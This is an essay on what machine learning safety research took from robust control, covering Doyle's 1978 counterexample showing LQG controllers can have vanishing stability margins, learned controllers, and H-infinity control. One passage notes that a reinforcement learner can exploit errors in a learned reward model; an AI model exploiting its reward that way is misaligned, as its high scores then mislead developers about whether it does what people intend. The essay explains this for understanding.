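# What machine learning safety research took from robust control, and what it missed

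## Feedback, model error and the two research communities

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs feedback systems to keep working when the model used to design them is wrong. It took shape in the second half of the 1970s. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, builds programs that improve their choices by acting and observing the results. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In all three fields, a machine acts on a world that its designers have described imperfectly, and the error in the description feeds back through the machine's actions. Control engineers had theorems about this problem long before anyone trained a large neural network. Seven cases from 1978 to the present provide evidence of how much of that knowledge reached machine learning, and how much researchers there had to rediscover or still lack.

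### The loop and its margins

*Introduction*, the opening of Laurent Lessard's control course, uses a shower to explain open-loop control and feedback. A bather who turns the knob to a remembered setting and waits is using open-loop control. This works as long as the remembered setting suits the current conditions, but it fails when the mains water turns cold in winter or somebody flushes a toilet. A bather who keeps a hand in the water and adjusts the knob is using feedback, or closed-loop control, which works even in a shower the bather has never used.

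Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, which here is the tank, the pipes and the tap. The controller is the rule that converts measurements into actions, here the bather's habit of turning the knob further the colder the water feels. An engineer usually designs the controller from a nominal model, the single best-guess description of the plant. A loop is stable if errors die away after a disturbance.

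Feedback can also cause trouble that an untouched plant would not have, because corrections arrive late. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, writes the temperature error T as

dT/dt = −k T(t − d)

where d is the time the water takes to travel through the pipes and k is the strength of the bather's correction. Everything depends on the product kd. Below 1/e, about 0.37, the water settles without swinging between hot and cold. Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, it swings and then settles. Beyond π/2 the swings grow. Exactly at π/2 the temperature oscillates steadily, and each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

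If the delay is five seconds and a bather who finds the water ten degrees too cold warms it by two degrees per second, then k is 0.2, kd is 1, and the loop is stable. It stays stable as long as the tap is less than 1.57 times as powerful as the bather assumed, and that factor is the gain margin. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. Here it is about 33 degrees, or nearly three seconds of further delay. If the water took eight seconds to arrive, the same bather would never get the temperature right.

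The calculation has the same purpose for real plants, which have more parts. Lessard's notes on *Stability margins* analyse a plant that has a phase margin of about 45 degrees and stays stable until the gain reaches 11 times its nominal value. They show that raising the gain reduces both margins at once. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, calls margins the safety factors of control, and the comparison with bridges and boilers is fair. The United States military required margins for piloted aircraft to allow for errors in the mathematical model, changes in the aircraft through wear, ageing and manufacturing tolerances, and mistakes in maintenance, according to the specification quoted in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980).

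The same specification told engineers to vary one feedback path at a time while holding the others at their nominal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues objected that in practice the paths vary together, as when an aircraft changes speed or altitude and all its control surfaces become more or less effective. Their small example has two control channels, and each channel, tested alone, tolerates any increase in gain. Yet with the numbers they chose, they could guarantee stability only while less than about 7 per cent of one channel's command leaked into the other. A leak of 8 per cent in the wrong direction does make the loop unstable, and testing each channel separately would not reveal this.

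This leads to the more general notion of an uncertainty set, the collection of plants around the nominal model for which a design must work. In MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a lecture for an introductory course, the true plant is (1 + δ) times the nominal one, and δ may be any number in a stated set. Gain and phase margins then correspond to two particular choices of set. For the shower, the set might contain every delay from four to seven seconds. A correction strength of k = 0.2 handles all of them, since 0.2 times 7 is 1.4. If the set stretches to ten seconds, k has to fall below 0.157, and the water takes longer to first reach the right temperature. Robustness nearly always involves some such loss of performance, and much of the later argument is about who should bear that loss and how large the set should be.

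Some members of an uncertainty set differ from the nominal model only in a parameter value, such as a delay of seven seconds instead of five. Others contain behaviour that the model's equations leave out, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. In Seiler's example of a voice coil motor, measurements from real motors scatter around the simple model, which becomes less accurate at high frequencies. Trying many parameter values does not capture the missing behaviour, because none of them produces it. Engineers usually bound the size of the discrepancy at each frequency and design for everything inside the bound.

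### Optimal control and the trouble with it

Margins belong to an older, graphical style of engineering. From about 1960 theorists preferred to write down what they wanted as a cost and to compute the controller that minimises it. The standard example is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The plant's condition at time t is a list of numbers x, its state, and the controller chooses a list of inputs u. The next state is a linear function of the present state and input, plus random noise, and the cost to minimise is

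J = E[ Σₜ ( xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ ) ]

Here E denotes the average over the noise. The matrix Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. Both penalties apply to squared quantities, so doubling an error quadruples its penalty. For a long horizon, the best controller multiplies the measured state by a fixed matrix, u = −Kx. The designer computes K from the model, Q and R by solving the Riccati equation. Under the usual conditions, this controller also stabilizes the nominal model. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that, without noise, the total remaining penalty falls at each step by exactly the penalty just incurred, so it cannot grow.

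This guarantee can fail on a plant that differs from the model. Suppose that in the model every action shifts the temperature error one for one, with no delay. With equal weights on error and effort, the Riccati equation gives a gain K of about 0.62, so the controller corrects 62 per cent of the error at each step. Making the weight on effort ten times as large lowers K to about 0.27. If the real pipes delay the effect of each action by two steps, the controller with equal weights is exactly on the border of instability, and at three steps it is unstable. The controller with the lower gain is stable at five steps but unstable at six. Both are optimal for the model and their own weights, but neither design accounts for the delay.

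LQR is robust in some respects. According to the MIT lecture, in continuous time and with sensible weights, it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees and remains stable if the gain falls by half or rises without limit. But LQR needs a measurement of the whole state, which engineers seldom have. The magnetic levitation rig in the MIT course has three state variables but sensors for only two, and computing the third by differentiating a measurement would amplify the noise.

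The Kalman filter estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements. It runs a copy of the model alongside the plant, predicts the next measurement, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the prediction error. The size of the correction for a given error depends on how noisy the sensors are compared with the disturbances acting on the plant. If the system is linear and the noise Gaussian (bell-shaped), no other estimate has a smaller average squared error. Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control feeds this estimate to the LQR controller as though it were the true state, and the combination is provably optimal for the nominal model. Control theorists call treating the estimate as the true state certainty equivalence. The term also covers the bolder step of designing a controller as though an estimated model were exactly true, which is the sense that matters for learning systems.

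The theory was elegant, but its first tests on realistic plants went badly. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount a classified study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended with an admission of "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a recommendation to use common sense. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that the Trident's depth-keeping loop became unstable when one of the controller's two actuators reached the limit of its travel. That problem led P. K. Wong to write a 1975 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from which much of the later theory of stability margins grew. In 1978 John Doyle proved that an LQG controller can have arbitrarily small stability margins.

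Safonov and Fan trace the turn from optimality to robustness to Michael Athans's laboratory at MIT in 1975. Safonov was a student there, so this is a participant's history, and it gives the laboratory a favorable role. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, remembers more of a quarrel, in which defenders of LQG cited the guaranteed margins of LQR as a sign of inherent robustness. Doyle concludes that those guarantees "were of no practical value". The two accounts agree that the failures of optimal control came from assuming a sufficiently accurate model.

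Control researchers had raised these problems before the failures occurred. In 1971 Athans himself said that the field's most pressing need was to deal with modelling inaccuracy, and in the same year Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran complained that LQG did not address changes of gain in several loops at once. By 1975, according to Safonov and Fan, most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods in which margins were routine. Researchers can lose track of their own field's results within a generation, so it is less surprising that those in a neighbouring field missed them.

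### The same problem with the model unknown

In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) describes reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. The learner cannot solve for the best controller because it does not know the rule that determines the next state. Instead, it tries a controller on the plant or a simulator, records the states, actions and rewards, adjusts the controller, and tries again. Some methods fit a model to these records and then plan with it. Planning as though the fitted model were true is certainty equivalence in the bolder sense. Model-free methods skip the model and either estimate the long-run value of actions or adjust the controller directly towards higher reward.

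Sutton, Barto and Williams (1992) stated this kinship in the title of a paper for control engineers, *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. Seiler notes that LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations, which is why a theorem about LQG can bear on learned controllers. The two fields nevertheless came to use different terms. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook has introduced many students to reinforcement learning, explain in a footnote to the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that they preferred "agent", "environment" and "action" to the engineers' terms because a wider audience would understand them.

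| Control engineering | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Plant | Environment |
| Controller | Policy (the agent's rule for acting) |
| Control signal or input, u | Action, a |
| State, x | State, s |
| Cost, to minimise | Reward, to maximise |
| Cost-to-go | Value function, with the sign reversed |
| Equation of motion plus a disturbance | Probabilities of the next state |
| System identification | Model learning |
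| Persistent excitation (inputs varied enough to reveal the plant) | Exploration |

Most rows are direct translations; a reward, for example, is a negative cost. The last two are looser, since a learner may explore or model only what its task needs. The two fields also tend to use cost and reward differently. A control engineer's cost is typically zero at some target, and the aim is to reach that target and stay there. Reinforcement learning researchers tend to maximize a quantity that has no target, which Vernade and colleagues illustrate with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot commonly used as a benchmark. A control engineer would have each of its six joints follow a planned angle, while a reinforcement learning researcher rewards speed and leaves the gait open. When a quantity is maximized without limit, the result depends more heavily on how that quantity is defined.

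Sutton and Barto write that rewards must truly indicate what the designer wants accomplished. They warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The designer can reward the program for winning instead. Nobody can write down an equivalent rule for a helpful and honest answer to a question, so developers of language models learn the reward from people. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each person prefers. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. In the usual formula, the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is its score minus the second answer's, so people should prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, developers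 use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The prompt is the state and the answer is the action. The resulting model is aligned to the extent that it does what its developers and users intend, including in situations that no comparison covered. A high score is evidence of alignment only while the reward model still predicts human judgement well.

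In classical control, the main concern is error in the model of the plant. Recht remarks that engineers typically have to take the dynamics as given but can design the cost function entirely themselves. With a reward model, the cost function is itself estimated from data, and the optimiser can exploit errors in it, much as an LQG controller can depend on errors in the plant model. The tools for handling plant-model errors may not carry over to reward-model errors. An uncertainty set for a motor is based on measurements of motors, and it is less clear what the equivalent basis would be for human judgement.

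### Telling transfer from rediscovery and neglect

A resemblance between two results is poor evidence that one came from the other. Engineers and machine learning researchers use much the same mathematics and could easily reach the same result independently. Within control, E. F. Mageirou and Y. C. Ho published a game-theoretic design method in 1977. Safonov and Fan report that others rediscovered it independently ten years later, when it became a standard route to H-infinity control, a method of designing for the worst disturbance. Rosenbrock's warning about simultaneous changes of gain went unheeded for some years. Safonov and Athans, however, did borrow an existing tool in 1976, when they applied George Zames and Irwin Sandberg's nonlinear stability theory, then about ten years old, to linear controllers.

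Four facts distinguish such histories in every case involving control and machine learning: whether the later work cites the earlier work; whether any of the later authors trained in control; how many years separate the two works; and whether practice changed, meaning what people build and test as well as what they publish.

Transfer means that the later work takes over the idea and cites the control literature for it. A textbook reference in the introduction does not count if the method owes nothing to it. Rediscovery means that the idea appears in the later work without the citation. An author's training matters most here, because someone who once took a course on robust control may have reused the idea without remembering its source, which weakens the claim of independence. Neglect means that the result was available and applicable to the problem, but researchers neither used it nor rediscovered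 it. The length of the delay does not settle which verdict applies, but it does affect how much was lost. A rediscovery after two years wastes little, while one after forty may have left a generation of systems without a known safeguard.

Because of the fourth fact, a single case can count as both transfer in the literature and neglect in practice. Researchers may cite a result, extend it and prove theorems with it while the people who train and deploy systems carry on as before.

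## Optimal controllers without safety margins: from LQG in 1978 to reinforcement learning in 2018

When the whole state is measured, LQR keeps the plant stable if the plant's gain rises by any amount or falls by up to half, or if the phase lag increases by up to 60 degrees. Safonov and Fan recount that Wong proved the gain result in a 1975 thesis and that Safonov and Athans added the phase result a year later. According to the MIT lecture, the guarantee requires that the weight matrices Q and R have only positive eigenvalues and that the cost contain no products of state and input.

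For a plant with one input, the reason is geometric. Suppose an engineer cuts the loop at the plant's input, sends in a sine wave of frequency ω and records what comes back as a complex number L(jω). Its length is the amplification and its angle is the phase shift. The closed loop is on the border of instability if L equals −1 at some frequency. For an LQR controller, the Riccati equation implies that

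|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1

at every frequency, so L never enters the disc of radius 1 around −1. That disc covers the real axis from −2 to 0. To reach −1 when the gain rises, L would have to start between −1 and 0, inside the disc. To reach −1 when the gain falls, it would have to start at −2 or beyond, which takes a fall of at least half. A pure phase shift can bring L to −1 only from a point of length 1, and the nearest such point outside the disc is 60 degrees away.

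### Doyle's counterexample

By 1977 nobody had settled whether any of this margin survives in LQG control, where a Kalman filter's estimate replaces the measured state. The abstract of Doyle (1978), *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answers in three words: "There are none." The proof is a plant with two states:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The controller receives only y, the first state plus sensor noise v of intensity 1. A random disturbance w of intensity σ affects both states equally. The plant's true gain is m, which is set to 1 in the model. The quantity to minimise is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

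Both halves of the design have simple solutions. The LQR part is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The Kalman filter corrects each of its two state estimates by d times the prediction error, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The combined loop has four state variables, two in the plant and two in the filter, and its stability depends on the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. Only the last two coefficients of that polynomial contain m, and both must be positive for the loop to be stable. The last one is 1 + (1 − m)df, which gives the condition

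m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10, so m has to stay below 1.01. If the real plant's gain is more than 1 per cent higher than the model's, the loop is unstable. The full stability test allows the gain to fall by about 7 per cent. If the same controller could measure both states, the loop would be stable for every m above 0.2.

Raising q or σ increases f or d, which can make the margin arbitrarily small. Lowering q and σ helps very little, because f and d are always greater than 4, so the tolerable rise in gain is always less than 6.25 per cent. Doyle noted that designers, following the folklore of the time, were in effect raising q or σ. They reduced the penalty on control effort, or assumed more disturbance, as ad hoc ways to make a loop less sensitive.

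### Why the estimator removes the margin

If the model is exact, the filter's error evolves independently of the controller's actions, so an engineer can design the filter and the controller separately. But if the plant's gain is m, the plant receives m·u while the filter's internal copy receives u. The difference, (m − 1)u, acts on the plant as a disturbance produced by the controller. This disturbance creates an estimation error, and the controller acts on that error, which closes a second feedback path that was left out of the design.

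A steady-state calculation shows how strong this path is. A constant input u balances the plant at x₁ = mu and x₂ = −mu. A constant reading y makes the filter and controller settle at u = y·df/(1 + df). One trip around the loop therefore multiplies a constant signal by m·df/(1 + df), and the loop is stable only while this factor is below 1. When the model is exact (m = 1) and df = 100, the factor is already 0.99.

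The design has so little margin because neither the cost nor the disturbance model captures this motion. At the balance point x₁ + x₂ is zero, so the state penalty is zero however far each state has moved. A constant w also has no lasting effect on x₁, the only state the sensor measures. The resulting instability is a slow drift that a short test could easily miss. With a gain 2 per cent too high, an error takes about 23 time units to grow by a factor of e, compared with one time unit for the uncontrolled plant.

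As a remedy, Doyle suggested designing the filter as though the plant had additional, fictitious noise. He and Gunter Stein developed this idea in 1979, and it became known as loop transfer recovery. The designer adds the fictitious noise at the plant's input and increases it until the loop behaves almost as it would under LQR. The filter then accounts for disturbances where a gain error produces them, but it is no longer optimal for the real noise.

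### A learner reaches the same place

Doyle's counterexample holds however the designer finds the optimal controller. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a learner that never solves a Riccati equation would produce a controller with the same fragility. They discretized Doyle's plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds and set both the state penalty and the disturbance variance to 1,000. The exact LQG controller for this problem tolerates gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase shift of 0.07 degrees.

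The learned policy had two memory variables and four adjustable numbers, none of them tied to the plant's equations. The search ran 30,000 times, each time drawing the four numbers at random and improving them with 100 gradient steps on the expected reward. The best policy performed 8.3 per cent worse than the optimum. Its loop stayed stable for gains between 0.963 and 1.011 times the nominal value, and for phase shifts of up to about a third of a degree. This margin was somewhat wider than the optimal controller's because the search stopped short of the optimum, but a plant with 2 per cent more gain than in training would still make the loop unstable.

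Venkataraman and Seiler computed the reward and its gradient exactly, from equations that contain the true plant. This is a large simplification, because a real learner estimates both from trial runs. They also drew the random starting points from a region that includes the known optimum. The experiment therefore shows where a successful search ends up, but not how often a learner with limited, noisy data would get that close to the optimum.

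Venkataraman and Seiler improved the margins by perturbing the controller's actions during training. They multiplied each action by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b for every round of data collection. A gain that destabilises the loop produces an enormous cost, so the search moves away from policies that cannot tolerate it. They perturbed the actions because the effect of a gain error grows with the controller's action, whereas process noise does not depend on it. Adding more process noise shrinks the margins further on this plant, as the formula for d implies. Across values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 repetitions of each, both the margin and the cost grew with b, so raising b trades performance for robustness. Many robotics groups similarly train in simulators that randomly vary the plant's properties.

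A second test used a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion and a fast, lightly damped vibration. For this plant, Venkataraman and Seiler reported disk margins. A disk margin of 1.01, for example, means that the loop tolerates any combination of gain and phase change inside a disc reaching from 1/1.01 to 1.01. The optimal LQG controller had a disk margin of 1.009. In 25 training runs without perturbations, the learned policies had costs 4 to 18 per cent above the optimum and disk margins from 1.013 to 1.31. A policy close to the optimum may thus be fragile or fairly robust, and its reward is not enough to tell which. The margin has to be measured separately. Venkataraman and Seiler used the plant model to do this, though they note that the margin can also be estimated from data alone.

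This counts as transfer by the tests set out earlier, because the paper cites Doyle's note and builds on its example. But Seiler is a control theorist and the paper appeared at the American Control Conference, so although an idea from control had been applied to a problem in reinforcement learning, it may not have reached many people who train policies.

### Learned sensors and the price of accuracy

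In the counterexample, the sensor is simple and its noise is known. A robot with a camera needs a learned map from images to positions, and that map's errors change with the weather and the lighting. Dean, Matni and colleagues applied robust control to this problem in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019). They learned the map together with a bound on its error, treated the pair as a "virtual sensor", and designed a controller to handle any error within the bound. The guarantee covers states near the training data.

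Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that linear filters face a trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity to sensor noise. They measured accuracy by the filter's average squared error, and sensitivity by how fast this error grows when the noise becomes larger than the filter's designer assumed. Among the filters that meet a given limit on error, the least sensitive one becomes more sensitive as the limit tightens. Of the filters on this trade-off, the Kalman filter is the most accurate and the most sensitive. In a simulated vehicle that steered by camera, a controller with a Kalman filter followed its path better under the expected noise than one with a deliberately less accurate filter, but worse when the noise variance was 25 times larger.

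The theorem concerns noise statistics, so it does not explain the vanishing gain margin, although both involve a filter that responds strongly to its sensor. Its notion of robustness is also narrow. For a stable plant, the least sensitive filter is one that ignores the sensor, but such a filter would be useless on Doyle's unstable plant.

The accuracy a robust design must give up depends on the plant. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) derives bounds on this loss. For estimation, the loss is small if the measurements reveal every part of the state about equally well. For control, it is small if the inputs can influence every part about equally well, and large if disturbances excite one part of the state far more easily than the rest. In the paper's experiments, the robust controller outperformed LQG when the model was a linear approximation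 of a nonlinear plant.

These results all concern how strongly a controller should respond to a given sensor. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) instead studied replacing the sensor with a better one. The task was to balance a one-metre pole on a moving cart using a camera, with the top of the pole hidden. The task gets harder for any controller as the highest visible point gets lower. For their cart, control theory implies that the loop must amplify sensor noise at some frequency by a factor of at least 2.1 if that point is 0.9 metres up, and at least 3.9 if it is 0.7 metres up.

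A reinforcement learner that received the last 200 position estimates followed this pattern. With exact measurements, it balanced the pole for the full ten seconds in every trial at 0.8 metres and in none at 0.7. With depth images, it succeeded in 69 per cent of trials at 0.8 metres. With ordinary colour images, whose position errors were about eight times larger, it never succeeded at 0.8 metres and succeeded in only 58 per cent of trials with the whole pole visible. An H-infinity controller, designed for the worst disturbance, deteriorated in the same way and usually did worse than the learner. Xu and colleagues attribute its worse performance to its linear model, which is accurate only near the upright position. The controller reached its best performance with only a few hundred data points, while the learner trained for up to 10,000 attempts.

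Here better sensing improved both performance and reliability, so accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They conflict when a designer makes the controller more aggressive because the sensor is accurate. Minimising the LQG cost does this automatically.

### Policy search without the full state, 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has concentrated on whether policy search can find the LQG optimum at all. With the full state available, the cost is shaped so that following the gradient leads to the best controller. *Policy Optimization in the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Problem* (2025) explains that most of the properties behind this result disappear under partial observation. One way to recover them is to feed the policy a record of past inputs and outputs. *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input-Output-History Representation* (Sadamoto and Tanaka, 2025) rewrites the controller as a fixed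 gain on such a record and proves that the search converges to points where the gradient is nearly zero. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) shows that with an infinitely long record and a condition on the loop, the gradient is zero only at the optimum, and that the error from using a finite record shrinks geometrically with its length.

These guarantees are for convergence to the LQG optimum, where the stability margin can vanish. A better search algorithm does not prevent this, and on the 1978 plant it would shrink the margin. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* leaves guarantees under adversarial conditions to future work.

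Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, connected fragility to the amount of data a learner needs, a question that the exact gradients of 2018 had bypassed. Suppose one number in the plant is unknown and the learner has N recorded runs. Once N is large enough, the expected cost above the optimum, for the worst plant in a small neighbourhood, is at least

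H / (4·F·N)

Here H measures how steeply the cost rises when someone designs the controller for a slightly wrong value of the unknown number, and F measures how much information each run provides about that number. The bound applies to every method that uses the recorded data to produce a stabilising linear controller, including methods whose controller takes a history of observations as input.

They then evaluated the bound on a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant, in which one number, r, sets both the penalty on effort and the variance of the sensor noise. As r shrinks, H grows like r^(−3/2) while F approaches a constant. Reducing r a hundredfold multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by a thousand, even though the optimal cost also approaches a constant. If the learner measures both states, the same reduction increases H only tenfold. Surprisingly, the learner needs more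 data when its sensor is less noisy, because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive as the noise falls, and an aggressive controller needs a more accurate model.

The same example qualifies the LQR guarantee. Lee and colleagues point out that in discrete time, even a controller that measures the whole state has no margin that holds for all plants. In their example, the tolerable rise in gain is smaller than 2√r. Postlethwaite (2000) wrote in an e-mail, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, that the margins of a sampled controller approach the continuous-time values as sampling gets faster. The example is consistent with this, since part of the state doubles between one measurement and the next, which amounts to very slow sampling. Reinforcement learning almost always works in discrete steps, so the continuous-time guarantee is a good approximation only when those steps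 are short.

The same work also contains a more favourable result for learners. If the family of models being fitted includes the true plant, certainty equivalence is as good as any method can be in the limit of plentiful data. More data does not fix the problem when the family excludes the true plant. Lee and colleagues show that a fixed error ε in one assumed coefficient adds a cost of about ε²H, which becomes arbitrarily large on fragile plants.

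### How typical is the counterexample?

The 1978 proof shows that fragile optimal controllers exist, but not how common they are. Sigurd Skogestad, a specialist in process control, raised this point in a letter to Doyle. LQG now runs almost everywhere as part of model predictive control, which recomputes an optimal plan at every step and carries out only its first action. Skogestad asked why there was so little mention of the robustness problem, and whether it had "disappeared" because engineers choose reasonable weights.

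Skogestad's own calculations suggest that the choice of disturbance matters more than the weights. In the original example, w enters both states, whereas a disturbance would more normally enter at the plant's input and directly affect only x₂. The table compares the two cases for q = 1. It also includes a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to an error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

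| Design for the same plant | Gain may fall to | Gain may rise to | Extra phase lag tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 | no limit | 62° |
| LQG, disturbance on both states, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9° |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61° |
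| PID | 0.33 | no limit | 46° |

Moving the disturbance changes little by itself. The margins return only if the designer also assumes a disturbance at least a million times as intense as the sensor noise, a technique called loop transfer recovery. An engineer who entered the measured noise values would still get a fragile controller. The PID row shows that the plant is not especially difficult to control, at least in terms of gain and phase. But the PID controller reacts so fast that its 46-degree phase margin amounts to a delay of only 0.08 time units, less than the 0.13 that the fragile LQG design in the second row tolerates.

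Doyle had asserted in 1978, without giving an example, that stable plants without awkward dynamics could produce the same failure. Skogestad also doubted this. The flexible aircraft is one plant, besides the original unstable one, whose margins can vanish. Lee and colleagues constructed a stable variant of the counterexample whose sensitivity grows at the same rate as the unstable one's. They concede that their main example is contrived and has no immediate physical application. But they expect similar behaviour in plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others, as high-purity distillation columns are known to do.

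Doyle's later view is milder than the original abstract. In his 2014 slides, *40 years of robust control*, he writes that LQG "can be gratuitously fragile" but "isn't completely useless", and that loop transfer recovery helps. He adds that no design method can guarantee margins for every plant, since some plants are hard for any controller. The pole with its top hidden is one of these, and no training method will remove the difficulty. In the 1978 example, the fragility comes from the objective and can be removed by changing it. An engineer who finds a small margin needs to know whether the plant or the objective is responsible, because the first calls for a better sensor and the second for a different cost function or noise model.

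### Whether control engineers learned it themselves

Safonov and Fan remember acceptance as "almost immediate", and more than 30 researchers met at a workshop on robustness within a year of the counterexample. The lesson also appears in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes (2010), which explain that state-space methods produce a controller very easily and advise students to spend the time saved on verifying that it is a good one.

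Other evidence suggests that uptake was patchier. According to Skogestad, reviewers of papers on simpler control schemes often object that predictive control comes with proofs of stability. Most of those proofs assume that the controller measures every state, which makes them proofs about LQR, and Skogestad cites the counterexample in reply to the reviewers. Ben Recht, who wrote *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, doubts in the blog post *At least it's an ethos?* (2 March 2026) that Berkeley ever teaches robust control. Recht calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" and argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. If so, practising engineers may avoid fragile LQG designs without knowing the theorem, because a controller with a 1 per cent margin would fail somewhere in those trials.

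A learned policy has that protection only if its developers run similar trials on plants that differ from the training plant. They will find little in the theory that prompts them to do so. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews 182 papers from ten years of conference sessions on combining learning with control. Its tutorial concentrates on controllers that measure the full state and discusses output measurements only at selected points. Its comparison of methods lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". Lee and colleagues call the insight about partial observation "largely absent" from recent work on learning-based control and reinforcement learning. The absence therefore extends to researchers trained in control, for whom Doyle's note is standard reading.

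## Planning against a worst-case adversary: H-infinity control and robust reinforcement learning

LQG control minimises an average over noise whose statistics the designer has assumed, and Doyle's counterexample showed how little protection this gives when the plant differs from its model. H-infinity control replaces the average with a worst case. The designer assumes only a limit on the disturbance's energy and looks for the controller that minimises the system's response to the most damaging disturbance within that limit.

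### From Zames to the state-space solution

In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) treated reducing a loop's sensitivity as an optimisation problem. For a plant with one input, the sensitivity is S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the loop response used earlier for the LQR margins. Feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency by S, so |S| is 1 without feedback and 0 for perfect rejection. Zames minimised the peak of |S| across frequencies, since the average can be small even when |S| has a tall, narrow peak. The LQR inequality |1 + L| ≥ 1 means that |S| never exceeds 1.

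The H-infinity norm is a system's largest amplification over all frequencies. For a stable linear system, it is also the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size, where a signal's size is the square root of its summed squares. Bounding this ratio also protects against model error, because of the small-gain theorem, which Zames published in 1966. The designer can treat the difference between plant and model as an extra system that takes in the loop's output and returns a disturbance. If the loop amplifies disturbances by at most γ, and the extra system amplifies its input by less than 1/γ, every signal shrinks each time it passes through both systems, so the combination is stable. The designer needs to know nothing else about the error, although methods for structured uncertainty can use knowledge of where in the plant it lies.

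Computing such controllers remained awkward until John Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (1989). The designer picks a target γ and solves two Riccati equations, one for controlling the plant and one for estimating its state. A controller that beats the target exists only if both equations have suitable positive definite solutions (positive definite matrices are the counterpart of positive numbers) and the largest eigenvalue of the product of those solutions is below γ². The designer lowers γ until one of these conditions fails. According to the 1988 conference version, the controller has as many state variables as the plant and a structure reminiscent of LQG. But because the eigenvalue condition involves both solutions, a regulator and an estimator that are each acceptable separately can still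 fail when combined.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

The same problem can be written as a game. Take the plant

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The controller observes x and chooses u. An imaginary adversary then chooses the disturbance w. The controller tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the sum over time of

x² + u² − γ²w²

The last term penalizes the adversary for the energy it uses. If the adversary cannot make the objective positive starting from x = 0, then the sum of x² + u² is at most γ² times the sum of w² for any disturbance w. This is the H-infinity bound. Tedrake (2024) derives the general continuous-time version in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*.

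Suppose the game is worth Px² from state x. For a given u, the adversary maximises P(x + u + w)² − γ²w². If γ² is greater than P, its best push is w = P(x + u)/(γ² − P). The controller is left to minimise u² + D(x + u)², where D = Pγ²/(γ² − P). Its best action is u = −Kx with K = D/(1 + D), and P must equal 1 + K for the guess to be consistent. Eliminating K and D gives

P = 1/2 + √(1/4 + γ²/(γ² − 1))

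When γ is very large, the adversary does nothing, P is 1.618 and K is 0.618, the ordinary LQR gain. When γ = 2, K rises to 0.758, and the adversary's best reply is to push the state away from the target by 19 per cent of its current value. As γ falls to √2, P rises to 2, which equals γ². Below that point the adversary can make its objective arbitrarily large, so no controller can guarantee a smaller bound.

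| Design | Gain K | Worst-case amplification | Average cost under random w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LQR | 0.618 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| γ = 2 | 0.758 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Limit, γ = √2 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

For these three gains, the most damaging disturbance is a constant push w. The state settles at w/K and the input at −w, so the energy ratio is 1 + 1/K². The amplification in the table is the square root of this ratio. The ordinary controller therefore already satisfies the bound for γ = 2, and designing for that value only widens its margin. The last column assumes independent random disturbances of variance 1, for which the average cost per step is (1 + K²)/(K(2 − K)).

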